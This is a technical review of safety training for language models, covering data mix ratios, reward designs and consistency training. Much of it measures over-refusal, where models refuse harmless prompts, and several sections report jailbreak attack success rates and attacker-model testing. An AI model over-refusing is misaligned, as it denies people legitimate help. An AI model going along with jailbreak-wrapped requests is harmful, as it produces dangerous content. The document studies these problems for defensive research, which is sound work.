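Adding general data prevented the collapse. Each cell below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

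| Model | Before training | 70/30 | 80/20 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4% / 86.2% | 28.1% / 94.7% | 25.8% / 94.7% | 17.7% / 92.4% |
| Fanar | 28.8% / 74.7% | Not in this sweep | 13.3% / 86.8% | 8.6% / 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.9% / 95.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% | 26.1% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 35.3% / 96.3% | 32.4% / 95.8% | 22.6% / 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 30.6% / 96.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% | 18.8% / 92.0% |

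For every model except Fanar, going from a 70/30 mix to 95/5 cut refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 13 points and refusals of harmful ones by only 2 to 4. Fanar refused more harmless prompts than any other model before training, and every mix reduced those refusals. But going from 75/25 to 95/5 cut its refusals of harmful prompts by 9 points and its refusals of harmless ones by only 6. After training on the 95/5 mix, ALLaM did better on both measures than before, while Fanar still answered a fifth of the harmful prompts.

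For each model, Zbib and colleagues chose the mix that led to the fewest refusals of harmless prompts while still producing refusals for at least 90% of harmful ones. The chosen mix was 95/5 for four models and 80/20 for Fanar, and the models trained on these mixes refused between 14.0% and 22.6% of harmless prompts.

The four 95/5 results don't establish a best ratio, because no mix in the study had a smaller share of refusals. All four selected runs exceeded the target, refusing more than 92% of harmful prompts, so a 97/3 mix might have done better under the same rule. Fanar's selected run only just qualified, at 90.0%. When the team repeated it with other random seeds, it met the target in two of three runs.

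The paper reports that raising the target refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 95% adds between 7.8 and 23.4 points of over-refusal. No Fanar run reached 95%. The 23.4 figure is misleading because it comes from ALLaM, whose 90/10 run narrowly missed the target. That run refused 94.8% of harmful prompts and 24.3% of harmless ones. If it had refused three more of the 1,254 harmful prompts, it would have met the target, and ALLaM's increase would also have been 7.8 points. An increase of eight or nine points is probably a fairer estimate for all four models.

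### How much of the difference comes from the ratio?

Zbib and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate the causal effect of the ratio, and that the mixes they selected may not transfer to other models. They tested six ratios on ALLaM, five on Fanar and three on each of the other models. The amount of training also differed between runs, and they no longer have a record of how many examples they used for each ratio.

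The paper reports five runs of ALLaM at 80/20, which refused between 83.9% and 94.7% of harmful prompts and between 12.2% and 25.8% of harmless ones. Refusal of harmful prompts therefore varied by 11 points at a single ratio, compared with a difference of 2 points between 70/30 and 95/5. The five runs were supposed to differ only in the order of examples in the training file, and the software reshuffled the examples by default. Random seeds can't easily explain the spread either, since repeating the selected runs with new seeds gave standard deviations of about one point or less. Something else must have varied, perhaps the number of examples.

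Training length can have as much effect as the ratio. In another ALLaM run at 70/30, over-refusal fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200. By then, the model refused 92.4% of harmful prompts. These results are close to those of the 95/5 mix.

After ten steps of training on refusals alone, Qwen2.5 7B refused 18.4% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones. Its selected 95/5 run, which used mostly general data, reached nearly the same rates, 18.6% and 92.4%. Stopping at step 10 isn't a reliable method, since over-refusal had doubled to 38.6% by step 15. But for this model, the harmless data seems mainly to have made it easier to stop at the right point. ALLaM and Fanar benefited much more, and no refusal-only checkpoint of either model performed nearly as well as its selected mix.

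Preference training on an equal mix also had inconsistent effects. The team used 10,000 pairs that favoured refusing a harmful prompt and 10,000 that favoured answering a harmless one. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B refused fewer prompts of both kinds (13.7% of harmless and 89.5% of harmful), but Llama refused more of both (31.3% and 96.2%).

An automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the test responses, and its errors add further uncertainty. Two people labelled 300 responses without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard matched their final labels on 88.7%. A second judge matched them on 91.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

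The judge's mistakes tended to make the models look better, though. On a balanced part of the audit, its labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% for harmless prompts and 82.0% for harmful ones, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. The models may therefore over-refuse more than the tables suggest, and some that seem to meet the 90% target may miss it. Comparisons between mixes are more reliable, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on all of them.

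A ratio that works for one way of writing a language may also fail for another. The team tested the selected models on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. None refused as many as 90% of the harmful prompts, and three refused fewer than 55%. Llama came closest, at 88.6%, but it also refused 57.1% of the harmless prompts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) ran a smaller English experiment in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. They kept 394 refusals of one class of rephrased request fixed and varied the amount of general chat in the training data. As the refusals' share of the data rose from 2% to 30%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's over-refusal rate rose from 6% to 61%.

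### A ratio needs a denominator

The main WildJailbreak run used equal amounts of all four kinds of prompt, so the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in its safety set was 1:1. The safety set made up 40% of all the training data, and harmful prompts made up 20%, which is an 80/20 mix in the Arabic study's terms. All three descriptions are correct, so readers can easily go wrong if they compare ratios across papers without checking the denominators.

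| Source | Published figure | What it is a share or ratio of | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 1:1 | Harmful to harmless prompts in the safety set | Both contrast kinds, plus general data |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1:1 | Harmful to harmless prompts in all the training data | Adversarial benign only |
| Zbib and colleagues | 5% to 30% | Refusals in all the training data | General only |
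| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 2% to 30% | Refusals in all the training data | General only |
| Lambert and colleagues | 11.8% | The whole safety set in all the supervised data | Contrast prompts, plus general data |
| Xue and colleagues | α = 0.2 | The weight on refusals in the loss | General or matched |

Two 80/20 mixes can contain very different harmless prompts, even when the ratio is calculated the same way. A quarter of the harmless data in the WildJailbreak run consisted of contrast prompts, which are harmless but look harmful, while the Arabic mixes had none by design.

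The starting model also matters. The WildJailbreak model had to learn refusal almost entirely from its safety set, while the five models in the Arabic study already refused between 70% and 86% of harmful prompts before training. Those five presumably needed far fewer refusal examples to reach the same level.

The loss function can change the effective ratio without changing the data. Suppose that refusals make up a fraction r of the examples and have an average length of L_r tokens, while helpful answers average L_a tokens. If every token counts equally, the refusals' share of the loss terms is:

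r · L_r / [r · L_r + (1 − r) · L_a]

If 20% of the examples are refusals (r = 20%), and refusals are 50 tokens long and helpful answers 400, refusals get about 3% of the training weight when every token counts equally. They get 20% when every example counts equally. These lengths are invented, but refusals do tend to be much shorter than helpful answers.

Researchers may not know which weighting they used. Lambert and colleagues describe a problem in a popular training library, which weighted tokens equally when it processed two examples together but weighted examples equally when it processed them separately and then combined the results. The choice between processing them together or separately usually depends on how much memory the hardware has, so two teams with the same data and code could have trained on different effective mixes. Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the loss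 over all tokens.

### Is the trade-off forced?

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03), which seems to rule out a forced trade-off between the two.

The correlation covers only 21 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. It also depends heavily on Airavata-7B, which did badly on both measures. The paper's full results table lists 22 models. Without Airavata, the correlation among the other 21 is about −0.38, so models that over-refused more tended to comply less with harmful requests. This may reflect a trade-off that Airavata's results obscured, but it is also compatible with no relationship.

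A correlation across models doesn't show what will happen when a developer changes one model's mix. In the Arabic results, the correlation between refusing harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones was only 0.34 across the five models before training. Across the ratios tested on a single model, it was 0.88 for ALLaM and 0.98 for Fanar. These samples are very small, and the amount of training also varied, but both models showed a clear trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

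A measure from signal detection theory helps to separate how cautious a model is from how well it tells the two kinds of prompt apart. If a model refuses a share H of harmful prompts and a share B of harmless ones, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(B)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever its overall refusal rate. The d′ values below for the Arabic runs are calculated from the refusal rates above.

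| Model | Before training | 70/30 | 80/20 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.95 | 2.20 | 2.26 | 2.36 |
| Fanar | 1.23 | Not in this sweep | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.87 | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.91 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.29 |

Training on a mix made four of the five models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Fanar improved the most. Changing the ratio mainly changed how readily the models refused, and made little difference to how well they told the prompts apart. Within each model, d′, which measures that ability, varied by at most 0.16 between ratios, and the limited number of harmful test prompts could account for most of that variation.

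Qwen2.5 7B's collapse when trained only on refusals looks similar. Between steps 10 and 20, over-refusal rose from 18.4% to 65.6%, while d′ stayed at about 2.3. The model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before, but it had become far more likely to refuse both.

The choice of harmless prompts can affect d′ much more than the ratio does. When López-Ávila and colleagues added the harmless halves of boundary pairs to their political training data, d′ on the test pairs rose from about 1.8 to 2.9. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the improvement is probably smaller on other prompts, but the measured increase is several times larger than any difference between ratios in the Arabic study. The trade-off seems nearly unavoidable for a developer who only adjusts the proportion of refusals to general data, but much less so for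 one who can also change which harmless prompts are included.

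## Can a different training objective replace the harmless prompts?

All the remedies so far change the training prompts or the responses to them. A rival approach leaves out the harmless look-alikes and instead changes what training rewards, or which response the model has to match. This would save the work of writing and checking thousands of harmless prompts. The approach is also plausible, because supervised training on refusals does nothing to discourage refusing, and a different objective could.

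### Penalising refusals

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the most direct version. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on WildJailbreak's plain and adversarial harmful prompts, with no harmless ones. The model answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

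Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier that also served as judge in the Arabic study, then scored the reasoning and the final answer. The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is 1 if both parts are safe and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score h from a separate model:

| Response | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | min(−10, h) |
| Refusal | min(−5, h) |
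| Anything else | h |

For example, if h is 3, a safe answer scores 3, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. Since every training prompt is harmful, the objective penalizes the refusals that safety training usually tries to produce. The model scores highest when it gives a safe reply that isn't a refusal, such as advice on a lawful version of the request.

| Mode | Reward | Judged safe by Qwen3-235B | Judged safe by WildGuard | Refused |
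|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only model learned to refuse nearly everything, and the hybrid reward prevented that. But the rates in the refusal column seem to cover all 2,210 test prompts, 2,000 harmful and 210 adversarial benign, because no whole number of prompts out of 210 gives 5.3% or 6.5%. The column therefore doesn't show how often the models refused benign prompts.

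On that reading, the guard-only model refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts in non-thinking mode, even if it refused every harmful one. The hybrid model refused about 117 prompts in total, which could all be harmful or could include more than half of the harmless ones. Its over-refusal is probably low, but these figures don't establish that.

The hybrid model replied to at least 94% of the harmful prompts with something other than a refusal. The two judges differed by 12 to 14 percentage points on how safe its responses were. Penalising refusal pushes a model towards hedged or indirect answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that judges disagree most about such answers.

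### Matching the answer to the plain request

Consistency training uses the model's own refusal of a plain request as the target for the disguised version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in several kinds of jailbreak and kept only the pairs of plain and wrapped requests on which the model behaved inconsistently. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, and training made one pass over them.

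The table shows results before and after this training, with over-refusal converted from the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Model | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | XSTest safe prompts refused | WildJailbreak adversarial benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 30.2% → 32.6% | 4.8% → 7.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 25.6% → 27.9% | 6.7% → 9.5% |
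| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 10.5% → 14.0% | 1.9% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 7.0% → 7.0% | 2.9% → 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 47.2% → 8.4% | 10.5% → 22.1% | 1.9% → 26.9% |

The Gemma results are the best evidence for the rival view. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a similar number of jailbreaks without harmless prompts, and its refusal rate on adversarial benign prompts rose from 22% to about 80%. The Gemma models' refusal rates rose by 3 to 8 points. These tests are small, with 86 XSTest prompts and 105 from WildJailbreak, but that can't explain such a large difference.

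Gemini is the exception, because its refusals of adversarial benign prompts rose from about 2 in 105 to 28 in 105. The team notes that some of its other Gemini runs lost less helpfulness but kept only part of the safety gain. The Gemini version trained on an older model's refusals refused only 12.5% of these prompts, but its ASR on ClearHarm was 11.2% instead of 2.9%, so it may simply have been more permissive.

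The team still used harmless look-alikes to choose which trained models to keep, though none appeared in the training data. For each model, they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best balance between safety on HarmBench and compliance with the look-alikes in OR-Bench. Gupta and colleagues made no such selection, which may account for some of the gap.

A second version of the method matches internal states instead of words. It minimises the squared distance between the model's residual stream on the disguised prompt and the original model's on the plain one, averaged over all layers and over the final tokens that both prompts share. On Gemma 2 27B, this cut ClearHarm ASR from 71.3% to 13.5% with no increase in over-refusal on either test. On Gemma 3 4B, it only cut ASR from 88.8% to 72.4%, so the method can't yet replace harmless data in general.

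### Scoring the model's own attempts

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* applies the same idea to answers that the model writes during training. The model sees the disguised prompt and writes a response y. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token:

δₜ = log π(yₜ | disguised prompt, y so far) − log π₀(yₜ | plain request, y so far)

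Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the model starts to comply, the copy assigns those words low probability, so δₜ is large and training makes them less likely. Once the model refuses the disguised request in the way the copy would refuse the plain one, δₜ is near zero and training changes little. Supervised training pushes the model towards one fixed refusal for each example, even when it would already refuse in other words.

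The team used only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbreak. To test the result, they trained a separate attacker model against each target and gave it up to 40 attempts on each of 83 new requests.

| Model | ASR: before | ASR: supervised | ASR: on-policy | MATH-500: before | MATH-500: supervised | MATH-500: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
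| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The on-policy models resisted a determined attacker very well. The paper's text gives lower ASRs for the supervised Qwen models than its table does, which would narrow the gap. The title's "minimal capability degradation" doesn't fit Qwen3-8B, which lost about 22 points on this mathematics test and 19 on a test of graduate-level science. The supervised gpt-oss-20b's perfect defence means little, because the model had lost most of its other abilities.

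The main gap in the evidence is on over-refusal. The team writes that supervised training made gpt-oss-20b over-refuse much more than on-policy training did, but gives no figure. Its published over-refusal scores come from a separate experiment on training models to add safety warnings. There, on-policy training left two models at or above their original scores but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.89 to 0.81.

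Consistency training can also use harmless prompts. A model that correctly answers the locked-out car owner's plain question could learn to give the same answer when the question comes inside an elaborate scenario. Both teams trained their jailbreak defences only on pairs where the right response is a refusal, so a model could still learn to refuse prompts because of their style. Adding harmless pairs would require no new answers from another model. It would still require the adversarial benign prompts, and some of those ask the model to tell a story or play a role, which the answer to the plain question would not do.

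### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that reasoning models often decide to refuse before they have properly considered the request. Their remedy rewards a model for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning and then giving a safe final answer. OpenAI's moderation tool supplies a harm score for each category, and M is the highest of them. For reasoning z and answer y, the two rewards are:

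r_reasoning = min(M(z), 0.3)

r_answer = 1 − M(y)

Kim and Kumar's reward rises with harm in the reasoning and falls with harm in the answer. The cap of 0.3 stops the model from earning ever more reward by making its reasoning more harmful. Qwen's reward instead penalises any unsafe reasoning. Kim and Kumar's choice has a drawback if users can read the reasoning, since it may contain the harmful content left out of the answer.

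Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to the whole response didn't work well. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. The team then skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, but that made the reasoning less harmful, which defeated the purpose. The team succeeded by applying each reward only to its own part of the response. The final 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, averages the weights of four runs trained this way.

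This method still uses harmless prompts. They make up half of the training prompts, and the model is rewarded for answering them helpfully instead of refusing. A tenth of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, so contrast prompts make up about 5% of the mix. Kim and Kumar included harmless prompts specifically to keep the model from refusing everything.

The useful comparison is with models trained on the same prompts from the same starting point. The score combines the share of attacks resisted, s, with the share of ambiguous harmless prompts answered, c:

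score = √((s² + c²) / 2)

SEAR scored 0.930. Rewarding only the safety of the answer gave 0.892, and adding the reasoning reward without separating the parts gave 0.910. So the objective seems to improve the trade-off for a fixed mix, although this score slightly favours models with uneven results. A model at 100% on one measure and 80% on the other scores 0.906, compared with 0.900 for a model at 90% on both.

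Kim and Kumar also tried supervised training on the same prompts, using written examples of reasoning that begins harmfully and then turns safe. They report that the resulting model generalised worse, particularly against jailbreaks. The effect on over-refusal is less clear, because they describe the model as both compliant and over-refusing.

### Reasoning models trained without look-alikes

Training models to reason about safety does not seem to be enough to prevent over-refusal without contrast prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports XSTest results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that originally refused 1.6% of the safe prompts. The model refused 36.4% after training with the STAR-1 dataset and 41.2% after training with a method called SafePath.

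*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) contains only harmful requests, 1,000 of them filtered from about 41,000. Each comes with reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 applies a written safety policy before answering. Five passes over this set raised the 7B model's average safety score from 45.4% to 93.3%. In a further experiment, adding up to 915 harmless look-alikes raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 68.9% to 78.1%. Careful reasoning in the training responses evidently didn't make look-alikes unnecessary, and over-refusal was still 22% with about as many look-alikes as harmful prompts.

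In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) train a model to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with the words "Let's think about safety first" and leave everything after that untrained. They trained the 7B model only on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Fu and colleagues probably tested that model. If so, it surprisingly became prone to refusal even though this training contained no refusals. A model that learns to open every response with a thought about safety may refuse more often as a result.

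Jeung and colleagues mixed mathematics problems into the training of their 8B model. The trained model produced the safety phrase 0.22 times per mathematics problem, compared with 1.71 times per plainly harmful request. But mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests, so this doesn't show that the model can recognise a harmless look-alike.

The effect was milder in other tests. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that over-refusal on XSTest for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model in the same family, rose from 10.4% to 14.4% with STAR-1 and to 18.8% with another dataset, RealSafe-R1. It fell to 9.6% with the paper's own method, in which the model teaches itself to reason about safety rules. The larger model may be better at separating the two kinds of prompt. Different scoring could also contribute, since the untrained models' scores already differ so much. By contrast, Lee and colleagues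 found that training Qwen3-0.6B on direct refusals made it refuse 83.6% of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Where the contrast prompts went

Qwen's experiment used harmless look-alike prompts to train the judge, Qwen3Guard. Its more than 1.19 million training examples included pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. The pairs were meant to keep the classifier from treating words like "make" as dangerous, which is also the purpose of contrast prompts in a safety training set.

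The proportions of safe and unsafe examples still have to be chosen, but for the classifier's training data. Compared with an equal mix, doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples made the classifier more permissive on borderline cases. Using the classifier as a reward passes on the effects of that choice, along with the classifier's mistakes. On one test, about one in six of the responses that the 4B classifier labelled as refusals weren't refusals, so the penalty probably hit some acceptable answers too. A clear advantage of a classifier is that a team can build it once and use it to train many models.

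Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the starting model already shows on plain prompts, and the method's developers warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe if that behaviour is bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98% of the adversarial benign prompts before training, so it had already learned to handle them. A base model with no safety training would have no reliable refusals to copy.

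Changing the training responses can also reduce the need for harmless prompts. When Kim and Kim doubled their safety examples from 256 to 512, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 48% to 32% if the responses were bare refusals, but rose from 71% to 75% if they were explanations alone. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report less over-refusal after training a model mainly on a kind, principled character's answers to personality questionnaires.

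So far, a different objective seems to reduce the need for contrast prompts without eliminating it. The Gemma results suggest that some models could need far fewer, but Gemini, STAR-1 and SafePath show that training on harmful prompts alone can still go very badly. The easiest way to learn more would be to train the same model with and without adversarial benign prompts, using Qwen's hybrid reward both times, and report refusals of the 210 harmless test prompts separately.
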